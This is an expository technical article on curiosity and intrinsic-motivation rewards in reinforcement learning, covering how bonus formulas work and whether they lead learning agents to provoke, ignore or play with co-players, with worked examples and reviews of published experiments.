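# Curiosity and intrinsic-motivation rewards as causes of provocation between learning agents

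## How agents are rewarded for curiosity, and what counts as provocation

In machine learning, intrinsic motivation means rewarding a learning agent for something other than its task, such as reaching a place it has seldom visited or meeting an observation it failed to predict. Engineers use it mostly because reward in many tasks is so rare that an agent acting at random may never find any. Other agents in the same environment are often novel, hard to predict and responsive, so intrinsic motivation can reward one agent for disturbing another just to see what it does, even when this doesn't help with the task. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, and some curious agents ignore each other or end up playing together.

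The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with two students, one who does the mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for the grade. The analogy is limited because an artificial agent's "interest" is a number computed by a formula, and different formulas produce quite different behaviour.

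### Reward, and several learners at once

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each time step t the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, and receives a number r, its reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return,

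E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. A delayed penalty shrinks by the same factor.

With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that such a game has no single optimal policy, because each agent's best response depends on the others' policies. The others are usually learning too, so an agent's best response can change even though the rules stay fixed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where player B's best move changes once player A changes its habits, although nothing B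 can observe about the state has changed.

### The weight on curiosity

A curious agent adds two rewards together:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

The extrinsic reward r_ext comes from the task, such as points or food collected, while the agent computes the intrinsic reward r_int itself. The weight β sets how much r_int counts relative to r_ext. At β = 0 only the task matters, and at β = 0.1 the agent will give up to a tenth of a task point for one unit of intrinsic reward.

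Most designers set β by hand, and performance is sensitive to the choice. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a badly set weight can leave the agent worse at its task than one with no curiosity. A reported β is also hard to interpret without the scale of the intrinsic reward. Prediction errors vary widely between environments and during training, so Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, divide them by a running estimate of the spread of the intrinsic returns.

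The weight β can also shrink during training. If it does not, the bonus permanently changes the problem the agent is solving, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this may bias the finished policy away from the best one for the task. So if an agent disturbs others only because β is positive, the habit might fade during training or persist, depending on a schedule that somebody chose for other reasons.

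### Five ways to compute the bonus

For example, a robot pushes a door at the end of a corridor, and the door always opens onto the same room. Each formula assigns a different value to that push, and the value falls at a different rate as the robot repeats it.

The simplest novelty bonus counts:

r_int = 1/√N(s, a)

N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, including this one. The bonus shrinks with the inverse square root of N, the same rate at which the confidence interval around an estimate narrows, so it tracks how uncertain the agent should still be (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*). Plain counting is useless for camera images because they almost never repeat exactly. Bellemare and colleagues instead use a pseudo-count, inferred from how much a statistical model raises its probability for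 an image after training on that image once more. With either method, the bonus depends on how often the robot has been at the door, not on what the door does.

A prediction-error reward depends on what the door does:

r_int = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖

Here ŝ′ is the agent's forecast of the next state and s′ is the actual next state, so the agent gets the most reward where its forecasts are worst. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the formula to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. A well-known later version, by Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, measures the error in learned features instead of raw pixels. A network is trained to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after it, and the features are the ones it learns for that task. They are meant to leave out things like leaves moving in the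 wind but keep what the agent controls and what it can't control but can be affected by. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues give a vehicle driven by another agent as an example of the latter.

Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the forecast with an artificial puzzle:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The network f has random weights that never change. A second network, f̂, is trained to reproduce f's output on the observations x that the agent has seen. Its error is larger on unfamiliar observations, so the error can be used to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They used a training set made up mostly of zeros and found that the error on another digit fell as they added examples of that digit.

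Ensemble disagreement uses several forecasters at once:

r_int = Var[f₁(s, a), …, f_k(s, a)]

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models from different starting weights and on different random samples of the agent's experience. The models' predictions differ where data are scarce and converge as data accumulate. This should hold even for random outcomes, because every model comes to predict the same average, so the variance between predictions falls even though each prediction is still inaccurate. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, are less sure, arguing that for complicated behaviour the models' predictions never converge, so the agent is still attracted to noise.

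Their own preference is the learning-progress reward:

r_int = e(old model) − e(new model)

The agent's reward is the drop in its prediction error e from an older version of its model to the current one, so it gets little reward for what it already predicts well or cannot learn. The reward can be negative if the model gets worse. In practice, it is hard to choose how old the older version should be. Comparing with the model from one update ago gives a noisy signal, and storing many past copies of a large network takes too much memory. Kim and colleagues keep one old model and slowly update its weights toward the current ones.

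The table shows the five bonuses for the corridor door, calculated under convenient assumptions rather than measured in a real system. The robot's forecast is the average outcome of all pushes so far, counting one imaginary push on which the door stayed shut. The ensemble has two such forecasters, but one starts with an imaginary push on which the door opened. The gap between the two RND networks starts at 1 and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Learning progress compares the error on a push before and after the robot updates on it.

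| Push | Count | Prediction error | RND | Disagreement | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 25th | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 |
| 100th | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |

Only the decline within each column is meaningful, because β and normalisation set the scale. The count-based bonus fades by far the most slowly. At the hundredth push it is still a tenth of its initial value, long after the robot has learned all it can about the door.

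If the latch is broken so that a push opens the door half the time at random, the count and disagreement columns stay the same. The prediction-error reward stops falling and averages 0.5 indefinitely. This is a small example of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent keeps returning to a source of randomness that it can never learn to predict. Learning progress does fall, but on the hundredth push it is still about 0.005, fifty times its value for the working door. That remainder is an artefact, because a model that has just moved towards an outcome always looks better when scored on the same outcome.

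Bhaskara and Wang found a drawback of this sort in a simulated grid where half the cells showed a fixed pattern and half showed fresh random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. An agent that wandered at random had an error of 2.35. Agents rewarded for one-step learning progress did somewhat worse, at 2.94, and those rewarded for raw prediction error did far worse, at 7.11. RND had an error of 2.22 when its input was the robot's location and 6.84 when its input was the pixels. What attracts an agent therefore depends as much on the input the designer chooses as on the method, including whether that input shows other agents at all.

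None of these formulas guarantees that the agent learns anything. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with two permanent modes. One reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, and the other displays random digits whose probabilities the agent already knows. With a count-based bonus and at least 64 steps to collect it, every reward-maximising policy picks the display. An agent could similarly collect a bonus by prodding a neighbour whose response teaches it nothing.

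### A definition without malice

A second robot behind the door earns its own points by sorting parcels. Whenever the door bangs open, it puts down its parcel, rolls over to the door and pushes it shut. This is a contingent reaction, meaning behaviour by a co-player (any other agent in the environment) that depends on what the first agent just did. The first robot is provoking the second if it keeps banging the door because it gets intrinsic reward from the second robot's response.

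Provocation is an act that harms a co-player or invites a harmful response, and that rewards the actor through the reaction it draws. Harm to a co-player means lost reward by its own measure, such as parcels left unsorted. A harmful response is one that hurts anyone, including the actor, as when the second robot learns to jam the door on the first robot's arm. This definition is a stipulation. It deliberately leaves out intention because experimenters can measure an act's effect and the source of the actor's reward, but can't measure malice in a neural network, at least not yet. The first robot need not dislike its neighbour or even represent it as an agent. Its policy may treat the door as a way to produce high-bonus images, and the sorting robot as part of the mechanism.

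The same bang could instead be accidental interference or an attack for task reward. It is accidental interference if the robot leaves the door open behind it on its way to a charging point. The sorter loses time, but the robot would have taken the same route had the sorter never reacted. This is probably the most common way for learning agents to get in each other's way. The bang is an attack for task reward if the two robots compete for parcels and each interruption leaves more of them for the first robot. The disturbance then earns that robot task reward, and would earn just as much if the robot never observed the sorter's response.

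In harmless play, a curious agent gets a reaction from another agent without reducing that agent's reward. Kim and colleagues built an example in which a curious agent sits in the middle of a simulated room and can only turn its gaze. One of the spheres around it plays peekaboo. The sphere hides when the agent stares at it, starts peeking out if the staring goes on, and comes back into the open when the agent looks away. The agent can make learning progress through this exchange, but the sphere follows a hard-coded program and has no reward to lose. If the sphere had a job that hiding interrupted, the same staring would be provocation, even though the agent had not changed.

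Real cases will often be mixed, since a bang on the door can win a parcel and draw a response. The two parts of the reward simply add, so the advantage of an act over the best alternative splits the same way:

advantage = ΔG_ext + β·ΔG_int

where each ΔG is the difference the act makes to the discounted sum of one kind of reward. The clear case of provocation has ΔG_ext at or below zero and a positive total, with the positive part coming from the reaction. Where both terms are positive, it is more sensible to ask how much of the advantage the reaction supplies than to force a yes or no.

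### Testing for the motive

To tell which of these the robot is doing when it bangs the door, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the banging stops, because watching alone can't settle it. The tests below follow from the definition and are not an established protocol.

The obvious first step is to set β, the weight on the curiosity bonus, to zero and keep training the robot. Without further training, its policy would stay the same and it would keep banging even without the bonus. If the banging fades during training, curiosity was causing it. This doesn't yet show that the bonus came from the sorter, since the robot may have been earning it from the door.

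A replay shows whether the first robot bangs on the door for the sorter's reaction or for the door itself. The experimenter records the sorter's movements and plays them back on the original schedule, whatever the first robot does. There is as much movement to watch as before, but the banging no longer causes any of it. A robot that wanted the reaction should lose its reason to bang, though it may well stay and watch, while one that found the door itself rewarding will keep banging.

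Hiding the sorter's reaction from the first robot is a better test of whether that robot is attacking for task reward. The sorter still responds and loses time as usual, but the experimenter removes its reaction from the first robot's observations, both for choosing actions and for computing the bonus. If the robot still bangs the door as training continues, it was doing so to make the sorter lose parcels. The experimenter can also leave the reaction visible and subtract a task point from the robot for each bang. If the robot keeps banging despite the penalty, but stops once the reaction is hidden, task reward can't easily explain its behavior.

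The timing of the banging is weaker evidence of motive. Under a learning-progress reward, banging should decrease as the sorter's response becomes predictable and increase again if the sorter changes its routine, whereas banging for parcels should last as long as it produces them. Under a prediction-error reward, an erratic sorter could keep the banging going indefinitely, so persistence alone is little evidence of motive unless one knows the reward formula.

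Some agents, such as those built by Burda and colleagues, estimate extrinsic and intrinsic return separately. Comparing both values just before the bang with the estimates for leaving the door alone would show which kind of reward the agent expects from banging. These learned estimates can be wrong, and the intrinsic one does not show whether the reward comes from the sorter or the door, so they can only supplement the replay. The sorter's policy should stay frozen in all of these tests, because if it kept learning, a change in the banging might come from a change in the sorter.

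## Why another agent can stay surprising

Once the robot has learned what the corridor door does, pushing it brings less and less curiosity reward, whichever formula the designer chose. The sorting robot behind the door can remain a source of reward for much longer. The broken latch was a small example of the noisy-TV problem, which is named after a television showing static. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares an agent stuck in front of such a television to a gambler at a slot machine. Another agent can be as unpredictable as static, including in ways that a television can't be.

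### The television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested an already familiar thought experiment, the noisy television, in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents that learned from that point alone never found the goal, while those that also got a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

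The experiment used two kinds of features, which are ways of condensing the image before forecasting it. Inverse-dynamics features, described earlier, are learned by a network that works out which action the agent took. Random features come from a network whose weights are random and never change. The television drastically slowed learning with both, but when the runs went on long enough, some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

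Inverse-dynamics features should cope well with a television that changes by itself, because its pictures carry no information about what the agent did. Here, though, the agent had what Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues call a remote control in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021). The features are likely to retain a sudden change of picture because it is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. They should also retain a co-player's reaction, which is evidence of what the agent just did.

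The randomness can also come from the agent's own controls. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues also trained a prediction-error agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent had chosen. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary it couldn't tell whether its next step would take it across, so its predictions kept failing there.

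### What more data can remove

More data can remove reducible uncertainty but not irreducible uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of coins with unknown biases, which have both. By tossing one coin many times, an agent can learn that it lands heads 70% of the time, but it still can't be sure how the next toss will land.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues split a forecaster's expected squared error into three parts:

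expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. Bias is the error of a model too simple to fit the pattern, and variance is the error from having seen only a limited sample. More data reliably shrinks only the variance, so a curious agent should seek that out, but it observes only the total error. Some reward designs subtract an estimate of the noise. Burda and colleagues add that an agent with a perfect model still earns reward in a random world, because the expected reward is then the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A weak model or a restricted view can have the same effect even when nothing is random.

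A co-player can be hard to predict because it randomises, has goals or memory the agent cannot observe, is still learning, or responds to what the agent does. More data helps in only some of these cases.

### Co-players that randomise

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If a player favours either side, its opponent can exploit that. The game therefore has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, which analyses monkeys playing the game, explains that both players choose at random with equal odds in this equilibrium.

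Say a curious player forecasts heads with probability q, and its prediction-error reward is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Against an equilibrium opponent, the expected reward per round is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

This loss is 1.20 at q = 0.9 and 0.71 at q = 0.6. It is smallest at q = ½, where it equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). So even the best forecaster keeps losing 0.693 nats a round indefinitely, or 693 over a thousand rounds. Not knowing the odds adds very little to a learner's loss. A forecaster that starts with no idea of the odds and estimates the chance of heads as (heads seen + 1)/(rounds seen + 2) loses on average only about 2.7 nats more than the best forecaster over the thousand rounds.

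A steady curiosity reward of 0.693 per round can compete with a task reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, receiving it every round from now on is worth 0.693/0.01 = 69.3 units. In a preliminary test on five Atari games, Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight β of 0.01, and at that weight the pennies game is worth 0.69 task points. A single task point a hundred steps away is worth 0.37. An agent that could have only one of the two would keep playing pennies, assuming that nobody rescales the curiosity reward and that the route to the task point offers no surprise of its own.

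Of the five curiosity rewards, only prediction error stays up in this game, as it did with the broken latch. The other four fade.

Real opponents may be easier to predict than random ones. *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game* measures the randomness of people's play from how often they make each choice, given both players' recent choices. The measure is highest for fully random play and tends to be low for someone who follows a simple rule, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. Against an opponent who follows that rule 80% of the time, a forecaster that has learned this pattern has an average loss of 0.50 nats a round, compared with 0.693 against random play.

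### Hidden goals and memory

Suppose the sorting robot responds only to every third bang of the door. To a robot that predicts from the current camera image alone, the responses seem random and occur a third of the time. Its average loss remains about 0.64 nats per bang however many bangs it observes, because the image doesn't show how many came before. If it also kept count, it would have no loss once it had found the pattern. Without the count, its prediction-error reward persists, while its disagreement and learning-progress rewards fade as its forecasts settle on one third. Count-based and RND bonuses also fade if the same few images keep recurring.

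Lu and colleagues treat a dialogue partner as part of the agent's environment, where each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including the agent's latest message. An agent that predicts replies from the latest message alone will keep being surprised by some replies that earlier messages would have explained.

A co-player's hidden goal is a limited source of surprise because its behaviour gradually reveals the goal. If there are eight possible goals and the agent knows how the co-player would act under each, not knowing the goal can add at most ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats of surprise in total. Once the agent has identified the goal, this added surprise ends. But if the co-player gets a new goal in each episode, or a stranger replaces it, each change can add up to 2.08 nats more. Prediction error then returns at the start of every episode. Learning progress returns only if the agent has to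 retrain its model to follow the new goal, not if the model can already recognise a goal from the first few moves.

### Co-players that learn

When a co-player is learning, the agent's old data about it can become wrong. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use a version of matching pennies to show how far this can go. The prizes are things like ice cream and bags of chips, and neither player knows how much the other values each one.

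Player A wants to match B, who has been alternating and seems due to show tails, so A decides on tails. But if B is also good at forecasting, it foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both forecasts can be right only if at least one player is randomising. A rational player randomises only when its two options look exactly equally good, and if the prize values come from a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. So in every round at least one player is forecasting badly. This argument covers players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. In the published version of their paper, they conclude that some forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, whatever learning rule the players use.

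The players may be easier to predict for an observer than for each other. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour can look regular from outside even though the players never learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, for example, if each player always chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past moves, those frequencies approach the equilibrium. Prediction is harder for a player because the opponent sees each of its moves and can change its behaviour in response.

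Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) later reached a more positive result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for players who hold reasonable beliefs about that same class. Players who start with such beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other in a known repeated game, and their play approaches an equilibrium. The strategies in this class can be numbered one by one, whereas Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuum. In matching pennies, these players would still face about ln 2 of surprise a round, because an equilibrium opponent randomises. The method also can't be run exactly, because a program can get ever closer to the right answer but can't determine how close it is.

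Practical learning algorithms are much cruder than either of these ideals, but some are unpredictable because their interactions are chaotic. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* finds chaos when reinforcement learners play rock-paper-scissors. The rules of a chaotic system contain no randomness, but tiny differences grow until long-range forecasts fail. The number of available moves seems to matter. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even when each player has two moves, but it is low-dimensional, so a few quantities describe it and short-range forecasts should be feasible. In randomly generated games with many moves, *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) finds chaos of such high dimension that the strategies are effectively random. In other games in the same paper, the strategies settle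 down completely, so learning on both sides doesn't guarantee lasting surprise.

A co-player that keeps changing can sustain the learning-progress reward, which the fair coin could not. Suppose the sorting robot switches between two opposite responses, keeping each for fifty bangs, and the other robot's forecast moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. Just after a switch the forecast is off by nearly 1. The error then shrinks by a tenth with each bang, and by the next switch the improvements add up to about 1. The robot therefore gets about 0.02 of learning progress per bang for as long as the switching continues. It would stop being surprised if it learned the schedule, but a sorter that adapts to the robot has no fixed schedule to learn. (A target that keeps moving can also make training itself unstable.)

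Prediction error also jumps at every switch, while the count-based bonus keeps shrinking. The RND bonus keeps shrinking too, unless the new behaviour produces unfamiliar images. Disagreement can stay low even when the forecasts are badly wrong, if all the forecasters learned from the same outdated experience.

### Reactions to the agent's own acts

Another agent's reaction can be easy to predict. If the sorter always comes over and shuts the door, the agent learns to expect it given enough data, and all five rewards fade as they did for the door itself. But a reaction also gives the agent control over the timing. When the response is partly random or depends on something hidden, the agent can act to produce another surprise instead of waiting for one.

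Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call the equivalent in a television action-triggered noise. They tested it in a simulation of a car in a valley, adding a control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They then measured how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each agent explored:

| Curiosity reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
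|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Prediction error did by far the worst. The gap between disagreement and learning progress under noise is small given that each had only five runs, especially since the learning-progress runs varied by about 15 points.

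Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, found a sharper divide on three grid-world tasks with a distractor that depended on the agent's actions. Agents with prediction-error or RND rewards almost never completed the tasks, while those with disagreement rewards kept completing them throughout training. The RND agents did poorly even though OpenAI had described the method as immune to the noisy-TV problem. RND avoids forecasting the random outcome, but it rewards unfamiliarity, and each new random picture is unfamiliar.

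Neither experiment included a co-player. The results should carry over to a co-player that reacts at random, but less clearly to one that learns, because a learning co-player's behaviour contains patterns that television static does not.

### Counting combinations

With several co-players, a count-based bonus can stay high even if each one is dull on its own. If each of n co-players can be in any of m positions, there are mⁿ joint positions. Each additional co-player multiplies the number of states the agent must visit before they stop counting as new.

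For example, take an agent that stands still in a room divided into 25 squares while the co-players move about at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each co-player is equally likely to be on any square at any step, and that two can share a square. After 100,000 steps of waiting, the average bonus 1/√N is as follows:

| Co-players | Joint positions | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003 |
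| 1 | 25 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 625 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.93 |

With four co-players, the agent still gets 93% of the maximum bonus at this point, and most of the arrangements it sees are new to it. It has nothing to discover in them, because the co-players wander aimlessly and don't react to it. The bonus would be just as high if they were doing something important.

A small experiment shows a similar effect with RND. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze contained a number that changed at random at every step, which raised the total number of states to 371. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent built to reach a specified goal, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

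Exact counting is the worst case. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite earlier work in which count-based agents reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, which presumably had few enough distinct states to exhaust. Pseudo-counts can also treat a new arrangement as partly familiar if it resembles earlier ones. If the designer counts only the agent's own position, the top row of the table applies however many co-players there are.

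### Pong with curiosity on both sides

Curious agents can also interact peacefully instead of disturbing each other for fresh surprises. In the same 2018 study as the maze, Burda and colleagues trained two agents to play Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Both agents received a curiosity reward and no reward for points. Their rallies grew longer over training, until they exceeded what the Atari emulator could handle. The emulator then began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the players, so the final jump in game length came from a software failure, not better play.

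Curiosity can favour long rallies because the end of a rally returns the game to its opening position, which the agents have seen many times and can predict well. A long rally can lead to less familiar combinations of ball and paddle positions. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that normally marks the end of a game, so the agents' estimates of future reward continued past it. Losing was bad for the agents only because the predictable restart gave them little curiosity reward. Winning led to the same restart, so both sides did better by returning the ball.

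The incentive to keep a rally going depends heavily on the absence of a score. As an invented example, suppose a lively rally gives each player 0.3 units of surprise per step, while a restart takes 20 steps at 0.05 units each. Ignoring discounting, each player loses 20 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 5 units of surprise if the rally ends. If points are worth nothing, neither player should end it. If the winner of a rally gets one task point, winning is worthwhile when the curiosity weight β is below 0.2, since then 5β < 1.

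The experiment is weak evidence about independent agents. The two players shared the early layers of a single network, and training treated their moves as one combined action, so the result may be closer to one agent controlling both paddles than to two agents finding a common interest. OpenAI reports that a curious agent also tried to prolong the game against Pong's built-in opponent instead of winning. That opponent was separate, but it followed a fixed program and got no curiosity reward.

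An incentive to keep the game going doesn't make an agent cautious. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues noticed that RND agents often kept playing with dangerous objects after collecting the points they could reliably get, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and moving in between laser gates. The researchers suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

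## Which curiosity rewards draw an agent's attention to others

Another agent can stay surprising long after a simple object such as a door has become predictable, but so can rustling leaves or television static. An agent can look in only one direction at a time, so a co-player gets its attention only if watching that co-player brings more curiosity reward than watching something else. Two experiments seem to disagree about whether curiosity draws attention to co-players. In one, a curious agent watched lifelike co-players far more than random ones, while in the other, two curious agents showed no lasting preference for each other.

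### Four things to watch

Kim and colleagues designed the room for their peekaboo player to make the agent choose where to look. At each step the curious agent either holds still or turns 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees to the left or right. Each quarter of the room contains a few objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one or two plain spheres that act out one kind of behaviour. The agent can see at most one of the four behaviours at a time. The spheres have no faces or limbs, so only their movement can make one more interesting than another.

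Some spheres behave like inanimate things. They stay still, go back and forth between two points, or move in a random direction at each step, which Kim and colleagues call noise. The animate behaviours also follow fixed programs but are more complicated. In reaching, a sphere visits the objects in its quarter one by one, and the objects sometimes move. In chasing, one sphere pursues another, which escapes when it gets too close to the edge. In mimicry, one sphere wanders at random and another copies its path after a delay. Peekaboo is the only behaviour that reacts to the curious agent. All four animate behaviours have a predictable version and a partly random one, which makes eight settings.

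The agent has no task. It trains a model to forecast where the spheres will go, and its only reward is that model's learning progress, measured against a copy that lags behind. After each training update the copy's weights, θ_old, move slightly towards the current weights, θ_new:

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995. Here γ controls how slowly the copy changes and is not the discount factor. At each update, the copy moves 1/2,000 of the way toward the current model, so it lags by roughly 2,000 updates. The agent makes ten updates for every 40 steps it takes, so the reward compares the agent's current forecasts with those from about 8,000 steps earlier.

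### Noise, indifference and fading interest

Kim and colleagues counted two kinds of failure, indifference and fixation on noise. In a room with one static, one periodic, one noise and one animate behaviour, they called an agent indifferent if it divided its attention between animate and inanimate behaviours about as an agent turning at random would. In a room with three noise spheres and one animate behaviour, they called an agent fixated on noise if its ratio of animate to noise watching was more than two standard deviations below the random agent's.

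| Curiosity reward | Indifferent | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| RND | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Learning progress since the last update | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress against the lagging copy | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The prediction-error agents had the noisy-TV problem, in which unpredictable noise keeps producing reward. The disagreement agents did little better because their forecasters' predictions for the noise spheres never converged. With more than three forecasters, they might have done better. RND rewards unfamiliar observations, and the noise spheres moved over the widest range of positions.

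Learning progress avoided the noise in both versions, but the version that compared the new model with the one from the previous update usually produced no preference, because the two models were too similar for their difference to be a useful signal. A designer who chooses learning progress therefore also needs to compare the new model with an old enough one.

Hou and colleagues have since made the comparison without keeping the old model, by training a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been. Their agent visited about 1,434 of the 2,176 possible states in a simulated maze, despite a wall of random pixels in the middle room, but the experiment had no co-players. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a broader move in curiosity research from rewarding surprise to rewarding growing understanding. If the results of Kim and colleagues generalise, that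 move should make curious agents more interested in co-players they can learn to predict.

That interest doesn't last if the co-player's behaviour is fixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, attention to the animate spheres often rose early in training and fell once the agent could predict them well. None of the spheres kept changing its behaviour, but one that did could presumably have held the agent's attention for longer.

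Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to 371 training runs to see what determined the ratio of animate to noise watching. For the predictable reaching sphere, the fitted ratio was about 0.8 for an agent turning at random and 2.7 for one rewarded for progress against the lagging copy. The regression explained less than half of the variation, but the curiosity reward clearly mattered more than which animate behaviour was present.

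Peekaboo did not draw significantly more attention than predictable reaching, although it was the only behaviour the agent could influence. Mimicry and the partly random version of chasing did draw more. This is only mild evidence against the idea that a contingent reaction is attractive in itself, because the regression estimates one effect of peekaboo across all the curiosity rewards, which could hide a preference among the learning-progress agents.

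The agents that watched animate spheres also learned to predict them better. The final forecasts of the agent that used the lagging copy scored on average about 8 times as well as the random agent's in the mixed room and 14 times as well in the noisy room. The standard errors of these averages are large, at 3.6 and 5.3. The performance plots show only the best five of ten runs. Agents rewarded for prediction error or disagreement did worse than the random agent in both rooms.

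An agent rewarded for learning progress doesn't always turn to others first. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put a robot among objects that communicated and objects that did not. The robot began with activities that involved no communication and only later became interested in vocal exchanges, although it had no specific drive to communicate. The order probably depends on what the learner can make progress on soonest.

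The ranking of rewards also depends on whether the agent only has to look. It reversed when Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, required a virtual infant to point before its caregiver would play. RND agents started a game in 91% of episodes, compared with 14% for agents with the lagging-copy reward.

### Two agents on a circle

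The other experiment copies a psychology study in which two people feel for each other along a virtual line. Each moves an avatar with a mouse and feels a buzz when it touches the partner's avatar, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements at a set distance. When the avatars touch, both people feel the buzz, but when one person touches the other's shadow, only that person feels it. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares touching a shadow to looking at someone who is looking away. Human pairs spend most of their time with each other rather than with the object or the shadows.

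*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) replaces the people with two reinforcement-learning agents on a circle of length 1. At each step an agent moves 0.05 left or right or stays still, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The agent observes its own position, whether it was touching anything on the previous step, and its last action and reward. It can't tell from a single touch whether it has met the partner, the shadow or the object.

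Each agent also trains a small network to forecast whether the next step will bring a touch, and to give its confidence p in that forecast. In the condition that tested curiosity, the reward was

r_int = 1 − p if the forecast is right
r_int = pⁿ if the forecast is wrong

The agent therefore gets the most reward when a confident prediction turns out wrong. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist who looks for a situation with a strong prediction and then tries to contradict that prediction.

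Under such a reward, an agent does best by finding places where its own forecaster is overconfident, whether or not another agent is there. For example, suppose n is 2 and the forecaster is well calibrated, so that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. At confidence p, its average reward is p − p³, which peaks at about 0.38 when p is about 0.58 and falls to zero at certainty. But a forecaster that is 95% confident and wrong half the time earns its agent about 0.48.

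Fernando and colleagues ran the experiment five times and found no overall preference for the partner. In the run they present as typical, the two agents briefly showed a strong preference for each other around iteration 200. Early in training, most of the reward came from correct forecasts made with low confidence, but soon most of it came from confident forecasts that failed. The agents earned this later reward by touching something, moving away and coming back to touch it again.

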